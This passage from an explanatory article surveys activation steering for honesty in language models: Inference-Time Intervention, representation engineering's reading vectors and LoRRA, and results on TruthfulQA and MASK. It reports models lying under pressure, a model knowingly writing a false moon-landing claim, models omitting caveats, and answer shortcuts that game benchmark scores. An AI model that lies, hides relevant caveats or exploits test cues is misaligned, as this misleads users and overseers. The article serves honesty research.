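# Steering language models toward honesty: Inference-Time Intervention and representation engineering

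## What does it mean to steer a language model toward honesty?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing many intermediate numbers to produce each one. Steering means changing some of those numbers while the model writes, in order to change what it writes. Two research groups applied this idea to false answers. Li, Patel and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI, 2023), shifted a model's internal numbers toward values associated with true answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering* (2023), proposed a broader programme of reading and controlling the concepts a model represents internally, with honesty as their first detailed example.

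Both groups started from the observation that a model's internal numbers can carry better information about whether an answer is true than the model's own answers do. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internals of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, and compared their accuracy with that of the model's answers on *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, a test built around common misconceptions. The classifiers were more accurate by about 40 percentage points. The comparison is loose because a classifier only has to sort a finished answer into true or false, which random guessing gets right half the time, whereas the model has to come up with the answer.

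Zou and colleagues made a closer comparison, using multiple-choice questions from the same test. By the standard method, the largest model they tried, LLaMA-2-Chat with 70 billion parameters, ranked the true option first on 29.9% of questions. Ranking the options by an internal signal of truth raised this to between 66% and 70%. But simply asking the model to rate how truthful each option was got 59%, which closed most of the gap without using the model's internals. With the 7-billion-parameter version, asking barely helped (32%, against 31% by the standard method), while the internal signal still reached 55% to 59%. So the smaller model, at least, contained information about which options were true that ordinary questioning did not bring out.

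### Activations, probes and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. Each layer includes attention heads, which operate in parallel and bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The list of numbers that a layer or attention head computes for one token is called an activation.

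A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of a hundred numbers marks a point in a hundred-dimensional space, where distance and direction work the same way. If activations for true answers tend to lie on one side of this space and activations for false answers on the other, a classifier as simple as a linear probe can tell them apart. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true.

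Li and colleagues turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They ran every pair through the model, recorded the activation of every attention head at the last token, and trained a separate probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs. Many probes did no better than chance on the remaining fifth. The best probe, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time.

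The probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so its weights form a vector in the same space. This vector points in the direction in which the estimated probability of truth rises fastest, and researchers call it a direction for truth. They can also find such a direction by subtracting the average activation for false answers from the average activation for true answers.

A good probe shows only that information about truth is available at some point in the model. That information may not affect what the model writes. Zou and colleagues therefore separate correlation from manipulation. To learn whether a direction has any causal role, researchers have to steer the model by pushing activations along that direction and see whether the output changes, which might also make the model more honest.

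### The arithmetic of steering

Take an invented attention head whose activation has only two numbers, (1, 2), and suppose that the direction for truth is (0.6, 0.8). This direction has length one, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. How far the activation already extends along it is the projection:

1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2

Steering with strength 3 adds three times the direction, which is (1.8, 2.4), to the activation. The result is (2.8, 4.4), and its projection is

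2.8 × 0.6 + 4.4 × 0.8 = 5.2

The projection has risen by exactly the steering strength. The activation's component at right angles to the direction, along (−0.8, 0.6), is still 0.4. Steering replaces the activation x with x + αd, where d is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes toward falsehood, which is useful as a check.

In a real model, the lists of numbers are much longer, and the operator usually shifts them in several places at once, for every token the model generates. Later layers then compute with the altered numbers, so the shift may change more than truthfulness in the output.

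Steering, in its basic form, alters a model's intermediate computation without changing the text it reads, as prompting does, or its weights (the numbers it learned in training), as fine-tuning does. An operator can therefore adjust steering or switch it off from one answer to the next. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but customers of closed models normally lack. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection competition in July 2026, similarly says that studying deception in general requires models open enough for outsiders to examine.

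### Truthful and honest

Much of the dispute over steering depends on the difference between "true" and "honest", which have so far been used interchangeably. Zou and colleagues define a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements, and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes, even if that belief is wrong.

Suppose a model always answers that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, no matter who asks or how they word the question. (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave a similar answer when Lin and colleagues tested it.) If the model tells a worried user this, it is honest but wrong.

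Claude Mythos 5.1 provides a recent example of a lie. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model would write that the moon landing was faked when its operator's instructions steered it that way. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering, the model recognised that the claim was false, but it went along partly because it judged the request to be "low-harm". A model can also be dishonest while saying something true. If it has a mistaken belief and contradicts that belief under pressure, its statement might happen to be correct.

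Zou and colleagues therefore divide failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model's belief is wrong, and dishonesty, where the model does not convey its belief. An intervention that only made a model more honest would not change the knuckle answer. If steering corrects that answer, it has done something other than bring out a belief the model already held.

### How TruthfulQA keeps score

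Lin and colleagues wrote the 817 questions in TruthfulQA to test for what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model produces because they are common in its training text. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and some people answer them wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues tested a first batch on GPT-3, dropped the questions it consistently got right and kept 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test. Because they deliberately chose questions that models were likely to get wrong, a TruthfulQA score does not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

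In the written track, the model composes an answer and a judge scores it for truthfulness and informativeness. The judge may be a person but is often a language model trained on human verdicts. Claims must be literally true of the world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. But an answer counts as truthful as long as it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered every question with "No comment" would be rated perfectly truthful.

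That is why informativeness counts as well. In the 2021 tests, the best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged care, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The figures for a human participant were 94% and 87%.

Li and colleagues use true\*informative as their main measure, which multiplies the truthful score by the informative score. A model that always declines to comment scores zero because its answers are 100% truthful but 0% informative. The product can differ from the share of answers that are both true and informative. If half of a model's answers were true but uninformative and the other half informative but false, the product would be 25%, even though no answer was both.

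The multiple-choice track, MC1, instead gives each question one correct option and four or five incorrect ones, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025). In the original set-up, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer to the question, without showing it the list. The model scores a point if the correct option is the most probable. The options also have weaknesses. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), TurnTrout found that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions.

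Neither track checks what the model believes. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it would be hard to decide whether a model "really" knows an answer, and they now describe the score as a mixture of background knowledge and a truthful orientation. Zou and colleagues attribute most of the low MC1 scores in their experiments to dishonesty, because the models' internal signal of truth was much more accurate. That claim seems too strong. MC1 records which answer the model assigns the highest probability, and a model can assign a popular misconception high probability as text without trying to make anyone believe it.

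### How MASK keeps score

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to measure lying separately from error. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made "with the intent of causing a receiver to believe" it. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is debated, but they define belief practically, as the answer a model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

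Each of the 1,500 examples centres on a proposition that people can check, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt places the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement for an employer with something to hide. The testers record what the model says there. Separately, they put the neutral question to it three times. If the answers vary, they conclude that the model has no belief on the matter. For yes-or-no propositions they also ask two related questions, and if those answers do not fit with the first, they again record no belief. (In one group of scenarios the operator's instructions supply the relevant facts, and the testers skip the belief questions.)

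A second language model then identifies what definite position, if any, each response takes on the proposition, and a program compares the position taken under pressure with the tested model's belief. The response counts as a lie if the two differ and as honest if they match. Evasive responses and cases without a stable belief go into a third group. Ren and colleagues checked the procedure by labelling 150 examples by hand and found 86.4% agreement.

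The MASK benchmark builds intent into its scenarios instead of checking it in each response. It uses realistic scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone. This is reasonable for a fabricated statistic in a grant proposal, but more debatable for the moon-landing text that came up when Anthropic ran MASK on its model, which some would call writing on request. MASK also covers only false statements, so it would not count an omission as a lie. Anthropic found such omissions with a tool that translates activations into sentences. In some cases, the model treated a caveat as important but left it out of its response.

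The published honesty score on *MASK* is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples on which the model does not lie. Cases where the model evades or has no belief count toward the score, so a model can score well while rarely being honest. In the 2025 results, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 86.9% because it lied in only 13.1% of cases, though it was honest in just 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model, was honest in 47.6% of cases and lied in 26.6%, for a lower score of 73.4%. The highest scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard have since reached about 96%, but the score is still calculated the same way, and Scale Labs notes that unclear beliefs raise it.

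A reader raised this issue in the LessWrong comments under *The MASK Benchmark* and proposed a revised score. The benchmark's team replied that both measures were valid, but that dropping different examples for different models might make comparisons unfair. A steering intervention could raise the MASK score as much by making a model vaguer, or its beliefs less stable, as by making it candid, so researchers need to report the share of plainly honest answers alongside the main score.

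## How does Inference-Time Intervention work, and what do its TruthfulQA gains show?

Inference-Time Intervention steers a model by shifting the activations of individual attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and each head's activation is a list of 128 numbers. Li and colleagues shift the activations of only 48 heads, using labelled answers to TruthfulQA questions to choose the heads and the direction of each shift.

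### The algorithm

Inference-Time Intervention starts with the 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs and the probes described earlier, one per head. Li and colleagues use the probes only to rank the heads by how accurately each probe separates true from false answers on held-out pairs, and they keep the top K heads.

For each of these heads, the direction d is the vector from the average activation for false answers to the average for true answers, rescaled to length one. They also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along d, which shows how much the head normally varies in that direction. While the model writes, they replace the head's activation x with

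x + α σ d

at every token it generates. The other heads keep their own activations, although heads in later layers receive altered input.

Multiplying by σ scales the shift to how much each head's activations vary. If the invented head from the earlier example, with direction (0.6, 0.8), has a σ of 0.2, a strength of α = 15 moves it by 15 × 0.2 = 3, the same shift as before. At the same α, the shift would be five times as large for a head with a σ of 1.

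Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing the number of heads (K) or the intervention strength (α), so they tried a range of values and settled on K = 48 and α = 15. Shifting too few heads has a weak effect, while shifting too many disturbs heads that serve other functions. Fifteen standard deviations is far outside the normal range of a head's activations, so the later layers receive values that would rarely, if ever, occur in ordinary use.

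Developers can also build the shift into the model permanently. A layer multiplies each head's activation by a fixed matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream, and for the steered activation this gives

W(x + ασd) = Wx + ασWd

The last term is the same for any text, so adding up these terms for all the selected heads in a layer gives one constant vector. Developers can store this vector as a bias (a fixed number added to each output of the layer), so steering adds almost no computation. One of the method's inventors, posting as likenneth, released *honest llama2 chat 7B*, a LLaMA-2 model with the intervention stored this way. Anyone can run it like an ordinary model, but turning the steering off requires editing the weights again.

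### Results on written answers

Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, along with Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had made by training LLaMA to follow instructions. Language models trained as judges scored the written answers. The informative share in this table is the true\*informative score divided by the truthful score. Cross-entropy and KL divergence measure side effects.

| Model | True\*informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Implied informative (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence after steering |
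|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 2.16 → 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |

The rows come from different protocols. For Alpaca and Vicuna, Li and colleagues learned the heads and directions from half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The test questions were therefore new, but the same people had written them for the same purpose. For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues learned the heads and directions from only 5% of the questions, about 41, so its smaller gain does not show that the method works less well on that model.

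The 5% experiment is the fairest comparison with simpler methods, because each method had the same small supply of questions. Fine-tuning on them brought LLaMA-7B to 36.1. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples before the new question, brought it to 49.5, six points above steering. Combining prompting with steering gave 51.4. Li and colleagues saw scores vary by about five points between runs, so it is hard to tell whether steering added anything to a good prompt.

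A strong push in any direction might change a model's answers, so the researchers also tried other directions on LLaMA-7B. Without steering, the model scored 30.5. It scored 31.2 with a random direction, 34.8 with the direction given by the probe's weights, and 42.3 with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Only the last gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The probe's direction may do worse because a probe only has to find a boundary between true and false answers. When the numbers in an activation vary together, the direction that best separates two groups can differ considerably from the direction from one group's average to the other's.

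Li and colleagues also tested the direction they had learned from TruthfulQA on three other benchmarks in multiple-choice form. Accuracy rose from about 47% to 51% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from about 90% to 91% on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and from about 36% to 40% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). These benchmarks do not focus on popular misconceptions, so the direction seems to capture something more general than the answers to TruthfulQA, though the gains are much smaller than on TruthfulQA itself.

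### More truthful, less informative

The prompt in the TruthfulQA experiments included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain of the answer. As the steering strength α increased, the model gave this reply more often. The reply counts as truthful, so the truthful score kept rising, while true\*informative rose at first and then fell.

The drop in informativeness is clearest in Vicuna. Its truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its implied share of informative answers fell from about 93% (51.5 / 55.6) to about 84% (74.0 / 88.6). Roughly one answer in six gave the user no useful information, up from one in fourteen.

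However, non-answers can't explain the whole gain. Before steering, at most 55.6% of Vicuna's answers were both true and informative, because only 55.6% were true. After steering, 88.6% were true and 83.5% were informative, so at least 72.1% were both (88.6 + 83.5 − 100 = 72.1). Alpaca's truthful score doubled, while its share of informative answers barely changed. If the judges were right, steering replaced many false answers with true ones that had some content.

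The last two columns of the table show how steering changed the models' predictions on ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is higher when a model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. Vicuna's rose by 0.73, which means that the steered model gave the actual next token a little under half the probability it had given before, on a geometric average. For LLaMA-7B, that probability fell by a little over a quarter. KL divergence measures how much steering changed the model's full set of next-token probabilities, and is zero if nothing changed. It was also largest for Vicuna. Web text contains many of the misconceptions that steering is meant to suppress, so a higher cross-entropy does not necessarily mean that a chat model's answers are worse. But most web text has nothing to do with misconceptions, so a shift of this size suggests that the intervention affected much more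 than false answers.

### Shortcuts in the multiple-choice test

Many later papers measure steering by TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, even though its options can give the right answer away. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, used a decision tree with two rules to pick answers without seeing the questions. Only one option can be correct, so the first rule removes any option that would make another one correct too. For example, if "Jesus turned water into wine" were right, "water can be turned into wine" would also be right. The second rule picks the odd one out, because several of the wrong options are often variations on the same misconception. Guessing among the remaining options would theoretically score 79.6% on the 256 questions he studied. When a Gemini model applied the rules, it scored about 67%, compared with 22% for random guessing.

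*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* is the benchmark team's reply to a draft of this criticism. It says the shortcut is a problem only when testers depart from the original scoring by printing all the options and asking for a choice, which has become common. The team doubted that models had exploited the shortcut even then, because nearly all models did better on a new version with two options, where there is no odd one out. That is weak evidence, since guessing alone gets half of the two-option questions right. It is more reassuring that models' scores on the two versions were closely related. The team still recommended the new version, for which they had chosen each wrong answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the right answer in format and length.

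The matching was incomplete. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on half of the new pairs without showing it any questions. It picked the right answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. The model could use its knowledge of the world as well as style, so the result does not show how it identified the right answers.

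*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), an audit from the University of Utah, tested how well style alone separates TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. It described each answer by six surface features, such as length, number of negations and amount of hedging. A simple classifier using only these features told true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Negation was the most important feature. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is natural in a test about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "No", but a model could still gain points by becoming more inclined to contradict. Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 pairs on which their classifier does little better than chance.

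These flaws affect Li and colleagues' results unevenly. Their headline gains were on written answers, where the model has no options to compare. Their multiple-choice gains were modest (from 33.3% to 38.9% for Vicuna), and they used the original scoring, which doesn't show the model the answer options.

The surface cues could still have affected the directions themselves, which Li and colleagues computed from TruthfulQA's own true and false answers. If true answers contain more negation and hedging, the vector from the false average to the true average will partly point toward negation and hedging. A model pushed along it would contradict and decline more often, which would look like truthfulness on a test of misconceptions. The gains on the three other tests suggest that the directions also capture something else, but nobody has shown how much of the TruthfulQA gain comes from these cues.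 Relearning the directions from the 476 cleaned pairs would test this directly.

### Do the gains carry over to newer models?

While at Google DeepMind, Turner and his colleague Mark Kurzeja tried steering Gemini 1.5 models. Instead of using Inference-Time Intervention, they trained a vector on 256 TruthfulQA questions to widen the gap between the model's scores for correct and incorrect options. This raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 percentage points on the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, while placing the same questions in the prompt as examples raised it by only 4. A gentler vector that left other abilities mostly intact still raised accuracy by about 11 points, and another model chose the steered written answers in 56.6% of comparisons.

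The second version of Gemini 1.5 was better at learning from examples in its prompt, and steering lost its advantage over prompting. Steering still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the prompt with 256 examples reached 95%. Steered written answers were now slightly worse than unsteered ones, and the team ended the project. Few-shot prompting had also beaten steering on LLaMA-7B in 2023. The Gemini team also came to suspect that its vector worked partly by making the model spot patterns in the answer options.

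Independent tests of Inference-Time Intervention itself have also been discouraging. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, reimplemented it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer Meta model. The model gave answers that were both true and informative to 59 of 100 questions without steering and 56 with it. That difference is well within chance, and Sun tried no steering strength above 5, a third of Li and colleagues' setting, so this is a weak test of the method at full strength. In the same study, asking the model to reason step by step before answering raised the share of true and informative answers from 61% to 73%.

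Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, found that Inference-Time Intervention had barely any effect on LLaMA2-7B-Chat. With GPT-5.1 as judge, truthfulness rose from 56.4% without steering to 57.6% with it, and informativeness rose from 25.6% to 27.8%. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, tested the same method on the same model but with a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini, and found that truthfulness rose from 33.3% to 54.6%.

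The judges probably explain part of the disagreement. Choi and colleagues asked for a score between 0 and 1, while Zhan and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and Zhan's judge rated only 5.3% of the unsteered answers as informative. Sun found that the measured effect of another truthfulness method ranged from a gain of one point to a loss of 21, depending on which model judged the answers and how Sun worded its instructions. The gains that Li and colleagues measured in 2023 also depend on judges, so their scores are not on the same scale as those in recent papers.

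### REAL, a later way of choosing heads

Zhan and colleagues, who presented REAL at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, think Inference-Time Intervention often steers the wrong heads, because a linear probe can miss information that a head encodes nonlinearly. REAL therefore trains a small neural network for each head, which compresses the activation into a short sequence of codes and learns to give true and false answers different codes. It selects the heads whose codes separate the two most reliably, and steers the better-scoring heads more strongly. The steering direction is still the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

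REAL reportedly improves on Inference-Time Intervention's multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores by a relative 20% on average and 81.5% at most. The larger figure comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and is so high mainly because Inference-Time Intervention lowered that model's MC1 score from 40.2% to 24.5%. With REAL, it scored 44.4%, about four points higher than without steering. Across the seven models compared, Inference-Time Intervention did worse than no steering on four, while REAL did better than no steering on all seven, by between three and twelve points.

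Zhan and colleagues suspect that the Qwen failure comes from a newer attention design in which several heads share some of their computations. Even on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which has the older design, Inference-Time Intervention was sensitive to its settings. Its MC1 score peaked at 35.2% at a steering strength of 10 and fell to 26.1% at 20, below the unsteered 28.5%. Steering all 1,024 heads lowered it to 17.8%. REAL tolerated higher strengths, scoring 42.8% at 20.

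On written answers from the same model, REAL raised true\*informative to 21.4%, compared with 3.4% for Inference-Time Intervention and 1.8% without steering. Truthfulness and informativeness both rose, so choosing heads better may reduce the trade-off seen in Vicuna. Like Inference-Time Intervention, REAL learns from TruthfulQA's answers, and a network that is better at telling true answers from false ones may also be better at detecting their negations and hedges. But when Zhan and colleagues reused the heads chosen on TruthfulQA for MQuAKE and CLUTRR, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy improved on both. Surface cues in TruthfulQA would not easily explain those gains.

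## How are honesty vectors made, and do they reduce lying under pressure?

Inference-Time Intervention finds its directions by comparing true answers with false ones. To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues compared a model's activations when it was told to be honest with its activations when it was told to be dishonest.

### Extracting a reading vector

Zou and colleagues started with true statements from a dataset that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023, and placed each statement in two conversations. In one, the user asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest person. The statement is supplied as the model's reply, so the model only processes the text. They cut the reply off after each token in turn and recorded the activation at the last remaining token. Each activation from the honest conversation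 is therefore paired with one from the dishonest conversation for the same part of the statement.

Subtracting one member of each pair from the other leaves the effect of the instruction, mixed with quirks of the particular statement. To find what the differences have in common, the researchers rescaled them to the same length and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. That direction, the first principal component, is the reading vector, and each layer has its own.

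PCA measures spread around the average, so it would miss a change that is the same in every pair. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The shared effect of the instruction is the 3, but the two points differ only in the second number. Zou and colleagues solve this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The points are then (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which differ only in the first number, so PCA picks out the shared effect. PCA does not show which end of the resulting line corresponds to honesty, so they check which instruction each activation came from.

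This method doesn't require labeling answers as true or false, because every statement is true and only the instruction changes. Surface cues such as negation and hedging, which may have affected Li and colleagues' directions, should also matter less, because the same statements appear under both instructions. However, the reading vector could partly capture another difference between the two conversations, such as whether the model is playing an unpleasant character.

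The two kinds of direction may also be more alike than their training data suggests. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where a model judged its own wrong answer correct or its own right answer wrong. For four open models, Lu took the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers in one subject (mathematics or film actors) and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, this direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. A direction learned from truth labels may therefore largely track what the model takes to be true, which is closer to honesty than to truth. Lu selected for such conflicts and did not steer the models, so the result gives little evidence of how often this matters in practice.

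### Detecting lies

The reading vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions in more than 90% of held-out examples. But those examples came from the same task used to make the vector, and a model that lies in ordinary use may not have been told to. Zou and colleagues therefore tested the vector on replies where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to. In one scenario, the open chat model Vicuna-33B-Uncensored admitted to copying a friend's homework. In another, it told the police that a killing had been self-defence. The vector showed visibly more dishonesty in the activations for the second reply.

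They also built a lie detector, which reverses the sign of the honesty scores and adds them up over the middle 20 layers at each token. In one scenario, a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook must report their grade, which was a D−. The model's first reply was that it would admit to the D−. When the user asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, its answer claimed a B+, and the detector's readings rose. But the detector also flagged the words "say that I did better" in the first reply, which mentioned lying but rejected it. The detector may respond to the topic of lying as well as to actual lies.

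Steering worked in similar demonstrations. When a prompt told the model to lie about the world's highest mountain, adding the reading vectors made it correctly name Mount Everest. Without that prompt, subtracting them made it say the mountain was in the United States. These are all illustrative examples, and Zou and colleagues left a comprehensive evaluation of the detector to future research.

### Three ways to steer

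The simplest method adds the reading vector to the model's activations as it writes. The vector is the same whatever the user asks, which Zou and colleagues considered a weakness.

Their second method computes a new contrast vector for each input. The model processes the input once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and the contrast vector is the difference between the two activations. Steering one layer changes the activations in later layers, so the method computes each chosen layer's vector only after steering the chosen layers before it. The method takes more than three times the usual computation for every answer.

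LoRRA (Low-Rank Representation Adaptation) moves that work into training. Developers attach small matrices to the model's attention weights and train only those matrices, so that the model's ordinary activations come to resemble steered ones. For each training text x, the original model supplies a target at each selected layer:

target = r(x) + α [r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)] + β v

Here r(x) is the original activation, r(x⁺) and r(x⁻) are the activations with the truthful and untruthful instructions, and v is the reading vector. Training reduces the distance between the adapted model's activation and this target, over the reply tokens only.

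In their TruthfulQA experiments, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, so they did not use the reading vector. Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. The examples came from the general instruction data used to train Alpaca and had no truth labels, although the researchers used science questions with known answers to pick the best version. Developers can merge the trained matrices into the model's weights, so LoRRA adds almost no computation when the model runs.

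All three methods raised the MC1 scores of LLaMA-2-Chat. The last row of the table gives the scores from asking the unsteered model to rate how truthful each option is.

| Method | 7B (%) | 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Asking for ratings | 32.2 | 50.3 |

The contrast vector raised the 13B model's score by 18.1 points, but telling the model to be more truthful did not raise the standard score. Zou and colleagues used the original scoring, so the odd-one-out shortcut is unlikely to explain the gains.

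### Do low MC1 scores show dishonesty?

Honesty steering raises MC1 scores, which seems to support Zou and colleagues' view that low scores mainly reflect dishonesty. However, a model that is not hiding anything can also score low because of how MC1 scores answers.

*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) points out that the scoring is likely to penalise longer answers, because the probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of one half, a five-token answer gets 1 in 32 and a ten-token answer gets 1 in 1,024, even if the model would rate both equally true.

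A model's score also depends on how the answer options are worded. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that different ways of saying the same thing compete for probability. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to the true answer, spread evenly over four wordings, and 25% to a misconception that has one standard wording. If the test lists only one of the true wordings, that option gets 15% and the misconception wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) showed that unlisted wordings cannot change the model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. But TruthfulQA's options are mostly phrases and sentences that each have a very low probability, so the total for unlisted wordings will usually be much larger than that gap.

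The ratings in the table also count against dishonesty as the main explanation. Asking the 13B model to rate the options raised its score to 50.3%, about as high as its internal signal of truth, which scored between 49.6% and 54.2%. If the model were concealing its beliefs, it is hard to see why it would reveal them when asked directly. The 7B model's case is less clear, because asking it directly did little to bring out what its internal signal contained. It may have been concealing something or just been bad at using the seven-step rating scale.

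Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined the question more directly in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On three sets of questions, they looked for cases where a linear probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. These cases were rare on two of the sets. They were more common on the third, a collection of true and false claims, but the probe also made many errors there. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure. On science questions, GPT-J answered 84.1% correctly and the probe 88.6%. A weighted combination of the two reached 90.5%, so each seems to have had some information that the other lacked.

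Liu and colleagues tested base models without chat training, and LLaMA-2-Chat may behave differently. Still, their results show that a probe can be more accurate than a model's answers for reasons largely unrelated to lying. The MC1 gains are good evidence that honesty vectors change the probabilities a model assigns to answers, but weak evidence that they make it more honest.

### Results on MASK

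MASK is a more direct test of honesty than MC1. Ren and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on LoRRA, used it to test LoRRA on the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2-Chat. For comparison, they put a short instruction to be "honest and truthful" before the operator's instructions.

LoRRA raised the honesty score by 6.6 points for the 7B model and 13.1 points for the 13B model. The instruction, which is much easier to add, raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. Two models are too few to show that LoRRA works better on larger models.

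The score here is 1 − P(lie), so evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief count toward it along with honest answers. In Ren and colleagues' main results, the 7B model lied in 21.5% of cases and the 13B model in 24.7%. From those starting points, LoRRA would have reduced lying to about 15% and 12% respectively, and the instruction would have reduced it to about 9% and 16%. Both models were evasive or had no stable belief in roughly half of all cases, so some of the lies may have been replaced by evasion.

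Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, found larger effects by changing how steering is distributed over the layers. They extract a direction for each layer from honest and dishonest prompts, again with PCA, and add it to the residual stream with a strength that follows a bell curve:

α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − c)² / 2w²)

Here ℓ is the layer number, c is the centre of the curve and w is its width. If c is 16 and w is 4, for example, the strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

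Spreading the steering across layers in a bell curve raised honesty from 20.8% to 38.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering a single layer was less reliable. It lowered honesty from 27.0% to 24.4% on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 23.4% to 20.9% on Qwen-2.5-14B, while the bell curve raised it to 33.9% and 30.1%, respectively. On Mistral-7B, however, single-layer steering raised honesty from 18.9% to 40.7%, compared with 32.9% for the bell curve. On two of the models, the bell curve also beat spreading the same total amount of steering evenly over all layers, evenly over a band of layers, or at random.

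Góral and colleagues do not say which MASK score they use, but it is almost certainly the share of plainly honest answers. Their unsteered Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.8%, close to the 18.8% that Ren and colleagues found for that share and far from the 76.5% expected from 1 − P(lie). A model cannot raise this score by becoming evasive, which makes the gains more convincing in one respect. But some of the new honest answers may have replaced evasions rather than lies, so lying may have fallen by less than honesty rose.

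They tuned the layers and strengths on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. This probably inflates the results somewhat, but it can't explain the largest gain, 17.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Honesty on the tuning quarter would have had to rise by almost 69 points to produce that gain alone. More importantly, they did not compare steering with an honesty instruction, which had done about as well as LoRRA in Ren and colleagues' tests.

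They did compare it with LoRRA, and the bell curve produced larger gains on both models they tried. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) trained Llama-2-13B-chat so that its activations pointed in the direction of an honesty vector, and the results lean toward training instead. The test used 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie. In one, it played a travel agent on a large commission, and a customer asked about complaints. GPT-4 judged the trained model more honest than the original on 76% of prompts and less honest on 10%. For steering at run time, the figures were 52% and 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained model also did better than the steered one in a direct comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant. It remains unclear whether it is better to train an honesty vector into a model or add it at run time.

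*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reported that steering, including selective steering of dishonest-looking tokens, raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. This score probably counts evasions in the model's favour, because the starting figure is close to the model's 1 − P(lie) in Ren and colleagues' results (55.1%) and far above its share of plainly honest answers (24.7%).

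## What else does steering change, and is the model more honest or only answering differently?

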